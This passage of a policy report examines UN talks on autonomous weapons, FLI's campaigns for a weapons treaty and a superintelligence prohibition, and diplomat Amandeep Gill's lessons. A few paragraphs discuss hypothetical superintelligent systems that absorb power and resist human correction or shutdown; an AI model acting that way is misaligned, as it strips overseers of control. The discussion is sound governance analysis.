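| 2025 | 156–5–8 (6 November) | 164–6–7 (1 December) | Urge the CCW's parties to complete their elements |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 (October) | Usually follows in December | Call for negotiations |

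The drop from 164 to 152 in 2023 was mostly due to lower attendance, since ten fewer delegations voted three days before Christmas than in the committee. The committee votes show that support has hardly changed, although states voted on a different request each year.

Austria put forward the first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 42 co-sponsors. In it the Assembly asked Secretary-General Guterres to collect opinions from "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives" and report by September 2024, and put the subject on its agenda for the next year. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots*, a January 2024 statement, argued that the Assembly, where any UN member can contribute, would give more room to concerns that earlier talks had overlooked, such as ethics, human rights law and the risk of an arms race. States had opened a second discussion in New York but had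 ordered only a report. Guterres delivered it in August 2024, drawing on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries.

The 2024 resolution moved the most work to New York by approving consultations there during 2025, open to all Assembly members, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes them as the first talks on the subject to include all states. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* presents them as a way to advance slow-moving negotiations. The Assembly's own wording was more timid and described only a discussion, in which delegates were to "consider" the report from Guterres and to "further the international community's understanding of the issues involved".

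The Assembly did not order negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (December 2024), the second statement under that title. Yet only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution. Its sponsors had enough votes to pass a much stronger text over American objections, but they chose to soften it. They had also softened texts in Geneva, where they could blame the consensus rule. The Assembly did not require consensus, so that rule cannot fully explain their caution in Geneva.

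The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that officials from 96 countries attended, which is about half of the Assembly's membership. Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, opened the meeting by repeating their call for a treaty by 2026. Many states also asked for a treaty, and most of these wanted a strict prohibition on systems that behave unpredictably. Delegates also discussed the use of autonomous weapons by police, a subject that does not fit well into a convention about the conduct of war. Under the 2024 resolution, the consultations were meant to improve delegates' understanding and did not involve any decisions.

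In autumn 2025 the Assembly sent the work back to Geneva. It encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without saying where or how, but did not order further consultations. It called on the CCW's parties to "work towards completing the set of elements" that the expert group was preparing, "with a view to future negotiation". In the preamble it praised the chair's rolling text as "a significant milestone". The record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows that the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called the text "a modest approach" and regretted the loss of the consultations.

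The retreat was defensible. The expert group had one year left, and according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states had declared themselves "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW" that September. If the same governments had opened a rival negotiation in New York two months later, the objectors could have said that the CCW no longer needed to do anything.

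The committee vote of October 2026 went further, with 163 states calling for negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. The United States had neither opposed nor abstained in December 2023. Both its government and the question had changed by 2026, and the vote alone does not show which change made the difference. India, which had voted against the first resolution, did not vote against this one.

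After the review conference, the ICRC told states that they "must find a way to deliver on the call by 163 states", Anews reports. The vote had produced only a call, which states still had to act on. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had achieved less with 163 votes than supporters of the 2016 resolution on nuclear weapons, which convened a conference with 123.

A resolution that opened negotiations in New York would probably lose some of the 163, since voting for negotiations in general is easier than voting for a particular conference that the United States and Russia oppose. The number of countries that have publicly supported a binding instrument is a better guide to firm support. Docherty counted 91 in May 2023, and Stop Killer Robots counted 130 by August 2026. Both tallies come from campaigners, but if the later one is right, a treaty could pass at a conference that used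 the 2017 rules, since two-thirds of the UN's members would be 129. Some of the increase may be due to the regional conferences and the annual votes in New York, where governments that never spoke in Geneva had to take a position.

### Treaties without the military powers

The main objection to any of these routes is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the states that build the weapons are the most likely to stay out. Of the governments that opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained on it, Human Rights Watch named China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as heavy investors in military AI. If those five, the United States and Russia stayed out, the treaty would mostly ban autonomous weapons in countries that have none. Members with a well-armed neighbour outside the treaty would be giving up a weapon that the neighbour kept.

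Docherty argued in 2022 that the great powers' absence can help, because the remaining states can write stronger rules. She made this point about the nuclear negotiations, where no participating state had an arsenal to protect. She is right, though states can easily agree on a strong rule that requires them to give up nothing. She also argued that a strong treaty stigmatises a weapon, so that even governments that never signed lose some support from their allies and their own public if they use it.

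She regards the cluster munitions convention as the best proof that a treaty can achieve substantial disarmament even when some powers stay out. More than half of the countries that stockpiled the weapons, and two-thirds of those that had made or used them, took part in the Oslo Process. By late 2022 the convention's members had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, including 178 million bomblets, and there had been no reports of any member using the weapons.

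The evidence that the convention influences states outside it is weaker. In a Just Security article for the convention's fifteenth anniversary, Docherty (2023) noted that the United States had not used cluster munitions since 2003, apart from one attack in Yemen. Russia and Ukraine, neither a member, had both used them since the full-scale invasion and had caused hundreds of civilian casualties. She conceded that "no treaty is a panacea" but found it encouraging that other governments had condemned the attacks and that NATO states had turned down Ukraine's requests for the weapons.

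In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send Ukraine cluster shells because Ukraine was running short of ordinary ones. Britain, Canada and Spain, all members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, said publicly that they did not support the use of such weapons. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the convention, because it had decided that it might need cluster munitions against Russia.

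Stigma may well explain some of the American restraint with cluster munitions between 2003 and 2023. But the United States also had precision weapons in those years and mostly fought insurgents, so it gave up little by leaving its cluster munitions in storage. The restraint ended within about a year and a half once an ally needed them in a long artillery war, and the shipments went ahead despite other allies' discomfort. Stigma seems to change how countries outside the treaty treat weapons they don't need. It did not stop either army in Ukraine from using cluster munitions, and it did not keep Lithuania from leaving the treaty.

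Autonomous weapons are probably harder to stigmatise than cluster munitions. Unexploded bomblets stay in the ground, where a journalist can photograph them and an expert can identify the maker. A drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one with a pilot, so a government accused of using an autonomous weapon can deny it. Armies also value drones far more than they valued cluster munitions in 2008. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has called them "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Most of these drones still have human operators, but autonomy is an obvious next step for an army whose enemy jams the radio link.

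A treaty on autonomous weapons could also constrain countries that stay outside it, even without stigma. The cluster munitions convention forbids its members to help anyone with a banned activity. If US allies joined an autonomous weapons treaty with a similar clause, it could limit what the United States did from their territory or with their parts. Belgium, a NATO member, is among the sponsors of the 2026 proposal to negotiate. The United States would therefore press its allies hard not to join.

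A treaty that the majority wrote alone would therefore have the most effect on its own members and on states that might otherwise buy the weapons. It might slow the weapons' spread to smaller armies, one of the dangers the Assembly listed in 2024. It would have little effect, at least for some years, on the armies using drones in Ukraine.

### Whether to leave after 2026

Stop Killer Robots had already stopped insisting on any one forum. In its August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, the campaign told governments that the route was "less important than starting the process itself". If the review conference could not agree on a mandate, it wanted them to use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The campaign put that majority at 65, and a few weeks later Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations.

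This would be a way out of the deadlock without leaving the convention, but the text must be adopted "in the same manner" as the CCW itself. The objectors could attend, argue that this means consensus, and restart the dispute. A two-thirds vote would require the other delegations to overrule them in the first week, which the majority has so far been unwilling to do.

Since the conference, most public talk of leaving the CCW has come from people outside government. Cyprus Mail reports that some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider a new process. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are "increasingly prepared" to pursue them outside the CCW if it stays blocked. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said any new Oslo Process would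 depend on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028. Campaigners were angry about the result but less specific about the next step. Stop Killer Robots deplored a "watered-down mandate", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

In 2006 Norway announced a process of its own on the last day, but none of the seven governments that had proposed negotiations this time appears to have done the same. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" and that diplomats are very slow. Guterres, who had pressed for a treaty harder than anyone else at the UN, was due to leave office at the end of the year.

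Norway had an easier decision in 2006 than supporters of a treaty had in 2026. The CCW's members had plainly failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, so nobody could accuse Norway of abandoning a process that was under way. In 2026 the treaty's supporters had accepted a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument. If they leave before it runs out, Russia and the United States can blame them for its failure, the same charge of bad faith that worried some of them in 2022. Waiting would keep them in the CCW until at least the end of 2028.

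## The Future of Life Institute and the campaigners who kept to weapons

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the clearest example of an organisation that campaigns for both a treaty on autonomous weapons and limits on the most capable AI systems. Max Tegmark, a machine learning researcher at MIT, founded it with several colleagues in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It now employs more than 35 people in the United States and Europe.

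FLI worried about AI in general from the start and took up weapons as part of that worry. In January 2015, half a year before its first weapons campaign, it published an open letter urging research on how to keep AI beneficial. It later brought together the researchers and companies who wrote the Asilomar AI Principles, one of the first lists of its kind. The Geneva talks may have taught FLI something about treaties, but its interest in superintelligence did not come from them.

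### What FLI asked for, and of whom

FLI published its open letter on autonomous weapons in July 2015, and nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it. They argued that such weapons need no rare or costly materials, so if one major power built them, the rest would follow. The weapons would then become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", but they did not say who should adopt it.

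Three years later, in August 2018, an FLI representative read the letter aloud to CCW delegates and asked them to move towards negotiations on a legally binding instrument. In the speech, which appears in FLI's *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018), the representative also passed on a plea from 137 chief executives of AI and robotics companies and mentioned that nearly 240 organisations had pledged to have no part in making or using the weapons.

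In 2024 FLI published *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a short handbook with a list of myths, a history of the talks and a survey of government positions. FLI recommends the usual two-tier treaty and counts 119 states in favour of negotiating one, 10 against and 59 undeclared. The first figure slightly overstates support, since it includes China, which backs negotiations only "if and when conditions are ripe".

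FLI's most prominent event on weapons was a forum in New York on 23 September 2026, during the week when heads of government visit the General Assembly. Its co-sponsors were Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines, the ICRC, the UN human rights office and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. According to FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), ministers and UN officials there called on the CCW's review conference to open negotiations in November. Izumi Nakamitsu told the audience that the expert group's report was "not the ceiling, it is the floor". Christopher Musa, Nigeria's defence minister, wanted rules that also assured states that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests.

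On AI in general, FLI appealed first to companies. Brookings notes that FLI addressed its March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, to AI laboratories. The letter asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly.

FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, is shorter and much more demanding. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it. FLI said it aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. FLI did not name a body that should enact the prohibition.

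In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, called the statement counterproductive and complained that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He has a point, because a worldwide prohibition needs somebody with the power to inspect and punish, and many signatories of the two-line statement would presumably disagree about who that should be. But the researchers' 2015 letter had the same gap, and FLI filled it three years later by going to the CCW.

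FLI's advice to the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was more modest. Bello (2026), in *The Future of Life Institute Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*, asked the organisers to hold summits more often and to give senior officials a closed briefing on a recent cyberattack that an AI system had carried out almost alone. She asked the participating countries to name a national contact point for AI safety and to build up their own capacity to test AI systems. She also urged emerging economies to use their combined market power, including India's 900 million consumers, to get safety documents and advance testing from foreign AI companies. She did not ask for a treaty or an agency, or mention the CCW.

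In September 2026 a group of heads of state jointly called for control of frontier AI models. Brakel (2026), FLI's director of policy, responded for the institute in *We must pressure AI companies*. He wanted pressure on the companies to bring about immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

| Date | Subject | Whom FLI asked | What it asked for |
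|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Weapons | Nobody in particular | A ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| August 2018 | Weapons | Parties to the CCW | Negotiations on a legally binding instrument |
| March 2023 | AI in general | AI companies, then governments | A six-month pause in training the largest models |
| August 2024 | Weapons | Diplomats, in whatever forum | A two-tier treaty |
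| October 2025 | Superintelligence | Nobody in particular | A prohibition with two conditions for lifting it |
| February 2026 | AI in general | The New Delhi summit and its guests | Frequent summits, contact points, national testing |
| 23 September 2026 | Weapons | The CCW's review conference | Treaty negotiations from November |
| 28 September 2026 | AI in general | Anyone who can press the companies | Immediate limits on recursive self-improvement |

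In its requests on weapons, FLI came to name a forum, a kind of text and eventually a month. None of its four requests on AI in general was for states to negotiate a treaty in a particular body. On 28 September, FLI posted its account of the New York forum and Brakel's reply within about five minutes of each other. In the account it reported a call for states to negotiate in Geneva, while in the reply it wanted pressure on companies.

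This may be partly because autonomous weapons had a forum with a conference coming up, while superintelligence had no forum. (Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, has separately made a far more specific proposal for global caps on computing power.) But these documents offer little evidence that FLI took a treaty design from Geneva and applied it to frontier AI.

### What FLI says it learned in Geneva

In *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Jones (2020) wrote that the CCW talks had made little progress beyond guiding principles, "likely due in part" to the need for unanimity (strictly, consensus), and expected incremental progress at best. FLI still wanted a ban, but it was ready to support agreements in other forums, national rules, political declarations, or a statement of how existing law applies, like the one governments wrote for private military companies at Montreux in 2008.

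FLI's staff later took a firmer position on where a treaty should be negotiated. In the 2024 guide, FLI wrote that certain states had long blocked progress by "taking advantage of the CCW's consensus requirements" and that the General Assembly was now the most likely place for a treaty to emerge. Aguirre went further and told Computer Weekly that the treaty "needs to be negotiated in the UN General Assembly". He and Jaan Tallinn, another FLI founder, thought the CCW was highly unlikely to produce binding measures.

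In 2026 FLI nevertheless backed the CCW. It had reason to, since the expert group had just adopted a text and more than 70 states wanted to negotiate from it. Anna Hehir, FLI's head of military AI governance, said after the New York forum that states had "already agreed by consensus to a draft text" and that negotiations were the clear next step. She slightly overstated the agreement, which covered elements for an instrument whose legal status remained open. FLI had correctly identified consensus as the obstacle years before, but it returned to the forum once there was a chance of a mandate. Its view of consensus evidently did not determine its choice of forum even for weapons, so that view may not explain its approach to superintelligence either.

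FLI is blunter about timetables. Its guide warned diplomats that opponents of a treaty had "repeatedly seized on new CCW mandates as a reason to keep talking". The conference of November 2026 then ended with another two-year mandate. According to the Los Angeles Times, Tegmark complained that states had agreed it was sufficient to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", while the weapons enabled atrocities. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relays a fuller version of his remarks from The Guardian, in which he added that killer robots were already here and that world leaders had not risen to the moment. Hehir worried about who would get the weapons next. She told NPR that individuals and criminal groups could already buy or even build them, as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports.

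In New Delhi, Bello said she wanted shorter gaps between AI summits because AI companies now develop new models so quickly that an annual meeting may be too slow. The CCW's review conferences, held every five years, could be a further reason, but she did not cite them.

In its guide, FLI sides with Pakistan against India on definitions. It calls the demand for a definition "a red herring for some states" and tells diplomats that they need not agree on one before they start, because the negotiators of the cluster munitions convention left theirs until the end, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention while still disagreeing about which agents and toxins counted.

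The superintelligence statement also has only a loose definition (AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks"). FLI doesn't explain why, though one could infer that it had stopped worrying about definitions after watching the weapons talks. The lesson from those talks applies poorly to superintelligence. Everyone at the cluster munitions talks could recognise a typical cluster bomb, and they argued over the borderline cases. A prohibition on superintelligence has to stop a project before the system exists, when even its developers cannot be sure what it will be able to do. The rule needs some measurable sign of danger from the first day, and choosing that sign is most of the work of writing the rule.

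FLI also argues in the guide that bad relations between great powers are no reason to wait, since states concluded both the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. The argument is about autonomous weapons, but it would also be useful for the United States and China on frontier AI. The precedents are mixed. The superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it let them keep their own arsenals. Jones cited the biological convention as a treaty that had done good without an enforcement mechanism. That may be true overall, but the Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. A government that shared FLI's view of the danger of superintelligence would be unlikely to accept the risk of such cheating.

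The lesson about acting early is the hardest to trace to Geneva. The executives whose plea FLI read out in 2018 warned that "once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close". Jones wrote that once armies had built the weapons into their strategy or mass-produced them, the chance to prevent the worst had likely passed. Prohibiting superintelligence before anyone builds it follows the same logic. But FLI was set up to worry about dangerous technology in advance, so it would probably have reached this view even if it had never attended the CCW.

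FLI is also sceptical of voluntary commitments in both fields. Aguirre told Computer Weekly that voluntary measures on autonomous weapons were often well-intentioned but unlikely to curb the weapons' spread. Jones had already written that principles were not robust enough to govern AI in general and that the world had to "move beyond soft law". Jones's examples were the OECD's AI principles and those of the engineers' association IEEE, neither of which came from Geneva.

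FLI plainly states that some governments exploited consensus in the CCW, that mandates gave them time and that they used definitions to stall. These statements are all about weapons. One could infer from the order of events that FLI applied these lessons when it wrote its demands on frontier AI, but the demands themselves provide little support for this.

### Weapons as a precedent for AI

FLI explicitly draws one connection between the two subjects, and it predates the campaign for a pause. In 2020, Jones argued that letting autonomous weapons relieve people of responsibility for killing would set "a dire precedent" for keeping more powerful future AI systems under human direction. If the world accepts that an algorithm may decide whom to kill, Jones reasoned, it will struggle to insist on human responsibility in subtler matters, such as the use of AI in courts or hospitals.

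Tegmark was still arguing this way in February 2026, after the AI company Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War. In FLI's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), he said that "all AI systems should be under meaningful human control", especially those that could kill people. He wanted lawmakers to require this, so that people's safety would not depend on a company's internal policy. He also wanted fully autonomous weapons prohibited in the United States and globally.

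The argument has some force. Most people find the case for human control easiest to accept when it concerns killing, and a government that had signed a treaty requiring it there could not easily dismiss the same principle elsewhere. But lawyers are good at keeping precedents narrow. The ban on blinding lasers did not lead to limits on other military lasers, because its drafters made sure that it would not. The parties to the CCW also agreed in their 2019 guiding principles that measures on autonomous weapons should not hamper civilian research. If a weapons treaty repeated this principle, AI companies could quote it against anyone who tried to extend the treaty to them.

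"Meaningful human control" also changes meaning when it is applied to superintelligent systems instead of drones. For a drone, it might mean that a person approves the target, or limits the area where the drone operates and can call it back. With a superintelligent system, people would have to be able to correct or stop something that outperforms them at planning and persuasion. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, and wording agreed for drones would not help much.

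Jones also argued that autonomous weapons were an early test of whether the world could coordinate on AI at all. If states could not avoid an arms race in these weapons, it was "nearly impossible to see how a reckless race towards AGI" could be avoided. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.) By the end of November 2026 states had not passed this test. Taken literally, the argument now implies that a campaign against superintelligence is close to hopeless, but FLI has not drawn that conclusion. On the Wednesday of the review conference it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

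Aguirre offers a way around this problem in *Control Inversion*, a study that FLI promotes among its current projects. He argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to whoever built them. A government that fields an autonomous weapon expects to gain from it, while others suffer most of the harm. But if Aguirre is right, a government that built a superintelligence it could not control would itself be among the victims, so it would have a selfish reason to agree to a prohibition, regardless of what was agreed on drones.

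Aguirre's argument depends on governments believing that nobody would win the race. A government that expects to stay in control will see superintelligence as the best weapon of all. Jones's test then looks relevant again, because the same governments would be refusing for the same reason as in Geneva. The failure there would be a much weaker guide to frontier AI if Aguirre could persuade them.

### The campaigns that kept to weapons

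FLI is unusual among the groups that worked on the Geneva talks. The prominent demands of Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Reaching Critical Will and Beatrice Fihn's Lex International concern weapons, and no statement from any of them for or against a treaty on frontier AI has come to light. This does not establish that they have no view or have decided to stay silent, since they publish a great deal and any of them may have taken a position in a speech or consultation that attracted little notice.

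Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition, is the most likely place to find a shared position. For the autumn of 2026, it asked governments to declare in the First Committee that they intend to start negotiations urgently, and then to agree at the review conference to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The coalition has also spoken of "a future where technology serves humanity", but that phrase could support almost any policy on AI, or none, and it came at the end of an appeal about weapons.

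Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked the review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke on that occasion of "the existential dangers posed by autonomous weapons systems". She was talking about the weapons, but the phrase could easily mislead if read out of context, because people who fear superintelligence also use "existential" for the possible extinction of humanity.

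Article 36 is a British group named after the treaty article that requires states to check new weapons for legality. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the group criticised the British government for not joining the 42 states that were ready to negotiate, even though British officials kept saying that the CCW was their preferred forum. The group also regretted that the draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people. It considered such a prohibition critical and saw little prospect of getting one soon, but still supported negotiations.

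*Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025), by WILPF's disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, is broader in scope but still about autonomous weapons. The programme welcomed the New York consultations of May 2025 because they covered ethical, technological and security questions that the expert group in Geneva had tended to leave out.

Lex International might have the most freedom to take up frontier AI. The Express Tribune (2026) describes it as a philanthropic group in Geneva that funds work on key policy issues, a remit broad enough to cover much besides weapons. However, its known interventions in 2026, including Fihn's complaint about the outcome, concerned the weapons talks.

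The Elders are the nearest parallel to FLI among the sponsors of the New York forum. In 2023 they described the unregulated progress of AI as "an existential threat to humanity", called for strong international governance of the technology and proposed an international agency for it. In February 2024 they and FLI published a joint letter asking world leaders to deal with ungoverned AI alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and a member of the group, later signed the superintelligence statement, according to FLI's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Both organisations came to the subject with a general concern about threats to humanity rather than a specialism in weapons.

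The specialists come from a different tradition, usually called humanitarian disarmament, which bases rules on the harm done to people whom weapons have killed or maimed. In *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, Fruet (2026) reviews a typical autumn for this community, with autonomous weapons in Geneva, cluster munitions in Laos and various arms issues in New York. The website that carries her article lists ten issues, including landmines, incendiary weapons, nuclear weapons and killer robots, but not AI in general. A model that writes software has no obvious place on such a list, however dangerous it may be, because it is not itself a weapon.

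None of the five groups is known to have explained why it keeps to weapons, so the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances. The main reason is probably the harm that weapons are already doing. According to a UN report cited by Mother Jones, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, and some of the drones were semi-autonomous. A campaigner who works with such figures may well find superintelligence speculative, or think that other people should work on it.

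The campaigners also have tactical reasons to keep to weapons. Objectors in Geneva already argue that nobody has properly defined autonomous weapons and that new rules could obstruct useful technology. A campaign that also asked for limits on civilian AI would strengthen both arguments. It would also have to get its members to agree about superintelligence, when they joined to stop killer robots and don't need to agree on anything else.

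FLI's first weapons letter also contains a reason for separation. The researchers who signed it in 2015 compared themselves to chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. They did not want a few people building AI weapons to tarnish the whole field and provoke a public backlash that would "curtail its future societal benefits". They supported a weapons ban partly to protect the rest of AI research. Ten years later, FLI called for a prohibition on the most ambitious part of that research. A researcher could consistently sign the first text and reject the second.

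The two campaigns need different allies, and AI companies are the clearest example. In February 2026 Tegmark "highly" commended Anthropic and OpenAI for refusing to let AI kill people without meaningful human control, and urged other companies to do the same. In November FLI condemned Anthropic as reckless over self-improving AI. FLI can hold both positions because it judges the company on each issue separately, but a weapons coalition that wanted AI companies' help in Geneva would have a practical reason not to take up self-improving AI.

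## UN officials who moved from weapons talks to AI governance

The campaigners mostly kept working on weapons, but some of the officials who had run the Geneva talks moved on to AI in general. The main one is Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced him as his technology envoy on 10 June 2022, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Losing the Information Space* (2025). Gill has talked at length about what he learned in Geneva, so his lessons can be compared with the AI bodies the UN created while he was envoy.

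### Gill's career

Gill trained as an engineer and joined India's diplomatic service in 1992. He worked on the nuclear test ban and India's civil nuclear agreements, headed the foreign ministry's disarmament division, and wrote a doctoral thesis on how diplomats learn about nuclear matters in multilateral forums. After chairing the expert group, he ran the secretariat of a UN panel on digital cooperation led by Melinda Gates and Alibaba founder Jack Ma. He then directed a research project in Geneva on AI in health. His views on AI therefore draw on several fields, and he cites health regulators almost as readily as arms control.

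Anja Kaspersen was the UN's director of disarmament affairs in Geneva while Gill chaired the group, and later worked on AI ethics at the Carnegie Council, an American foundation. She and Gill looked back on the talks in a Carnegie Council podcast, *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023).

### What Gill thought the talks achieved

Gill had little freedom as chair. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) recorded that at the April 2018 session, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating new law, and about two dozen other states saw no need for it. Gill told reporters that month, "We are struggling for a good reason", explaining that the issues were complex, according to the AFP report *UN reopens talks on defining 'killer robots'* (2018).

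He described his methods in an article for the United Nations (2018). At the first session he put the points on which delegates agreed into a few short conclusions, which needed consensus. He recorded the range of opinion on the other points in a chair's summary, so disagreement did not hold up the conclusions. The 2017 conclusions were limited (the CCW was the right forum, and humanitarian law applied in full), but they let him narrow the next year's agenda.

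In 2018 Gill had delegates work through what he called the "sunrise slide", which divided a weapon's life into phases, from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and use, to an assessment afterwards. For each phase, delegates discussed what people would have to do to stay responsible. The group finished the year with ten guiding principles, some supporting "building blocks" and four policy options, one of them a legally binding instrument. He called this a plus for multilateral cooperation at a difficult time.

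As chair, he would naturally think well of his own report. His evidence that the principles mattered is modest. An exercise by the engineers' association IEEE, in which he took part, found that armed forces referred to them. He admitted to the Carnegie Council in 2023 that no international mechanism checked whether anyone followed the principles, apart from the legal reviews of new weapons that some countries conduct.

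### Definitions, experts and principles before law

On definitions, Gill wrote in 2018 that the discussions had moved delegates away from "the elusive silver bullet of a technical bright line" between the new weapons and those that existing rules could handle. He preferred to focus on the human role in the use of force. He told an interviewer in The Verge's *Inside the United Nations’ effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018) that he also wanted technology-neutral rules, so that governments would not have to rewrite them with each advance. His conclusion is closer to Pakistan's position than to that of India, which wants a definition first.

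The technology-neutral approach carries over to frontier AI only in part. A principle such as human responsibility for an AI system's actions will still apply as new models appear. But licensing or inspecting the most capable models requires specifying which models those are, which such a principle doesn't do.

Gill's second lesson was that diplomats could not succeed alone. He told The Verge that, in his experience of the past couple of years, states' chances of success would be "not that great" if they worked only through treaties and ignored national rules and industry. Companies had been reluctant to come to Geneva because they feared being associated with killer robots. Arms control specialists tended to think of weapons as discrete physical objects.

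He kept to this view in New York. In a 2024 TIME interview titled *Amandeep Singh Gill*, he said that a shared discussion could lead developers to see a problem and then go home and fix it, even if they would rather not say so in front of governments with a "regulatory pen". This may well happen with faults that are easy to fix, but it is less likely when the remedy is to delay a product while competitors release theirs.

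His best-known lesson from chairing the weapons talks is to agree on principles first. "You get what you can and then you build on top of that," he told the Carnegie Council. He explained that going straight to a treaty would take a long time and that consensus might yield only a common denominator without much meaning, while agreed principles could influence developers sooner. He said explicitly that the Geneva principles were useful for AI in general as well as for weapons. He also called the need for regular meetings to compare how countries apply them "a crucial point also for the Global Digital Compact", the UN agreement on digital technology that he was then preparing.

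Gill wrote in his 2019 essay *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* that binding norms would eventually be necessary, and he never presented principles as a substitute for law. In *A New Arms Race and Global Stability* (2020), he wanted an agreement in Geneva that every country would review autonomous weapons nationally and exclude those that could not comply with humanitarian law. He warned in 2023 that people would tire of principles that nobody put into practice, and in 2024 that purely voluntary commitments widen the "accountability gap".

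The later history of the weapons talks counts against Gill's method. Eight years after the first principles, states had built on them with further texts but had not agreed on a binding rule. Governments that opposed a treaty could also cite the principles as evidence that existing law was enough. Gill's defenders can reply that the alternative in 2018 was no agreement at all, which is probably true. But once everyone has accepted a set of principles, some states may want to go no further, and they have no reason to say so.

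### Gill on an agency for AI

No public statement by Gill for or against an IAEA for AI has come to light. The nearest thing is his 2019 essay, in which he argued that autonomous systems are "not well suited" to the hard law and intrusive verification that arms controllers usually seek. He gave several reasons:

- Lethal autonomy is a matter of AI spreading through weapons in general, so there are few separate systems to count.
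- The technology seemed to change about every six months.
- Checking training data and algorithms is a different kind of job from checking how a country makes nuclear or chemical weapons.
- Private companies hold most of the expertise and intellectual property, and they do not take part in disarmament forums.

Gill was writing about weapons, before anyone trained models on today's scale, so he was not rejecting an agency for frontier AI. His first reason applies poorly to frontier AI, since a handful of companies train the largest models in data centres that inspectors could find. The others apply quite well. The last may be even stronger now, although an agency could admit companies, unlike the older disarmament forums.

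Negotiators usually decide what to regulate and then how to check it. Kaspersen said in the podcast that she thought that with AI, they could agree only on what they already knew how to verify. If she is right, the technical work has to come before the treaty, which is another argument for starting with scientists.

Gill draws other lessons from nuclear history. He told TIME that the great powers missed a chance in the mid-1950s to prevent an arms race and then had to improvise after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He has also mentioned that one side chose to let the other learn about the electronic locks on nuclear weapons because this made both safer, and he would like states to share information about their AI accidents in the same spirit. More recently, he compared AI to electricity and the steam engine in an interview with NDTV. No single agency inspects electricity, so the comparison could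 count against having one for AI, but that is this report's inference rather than Gill's.

His superior, Guterres, was less cautious, and by June 2023 was a prominent supporter of an agency modelled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023) noted his support in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, which argued against the idea. Yasmin Afina worked at UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, so people within the UN disagreed about it.

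### The Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact

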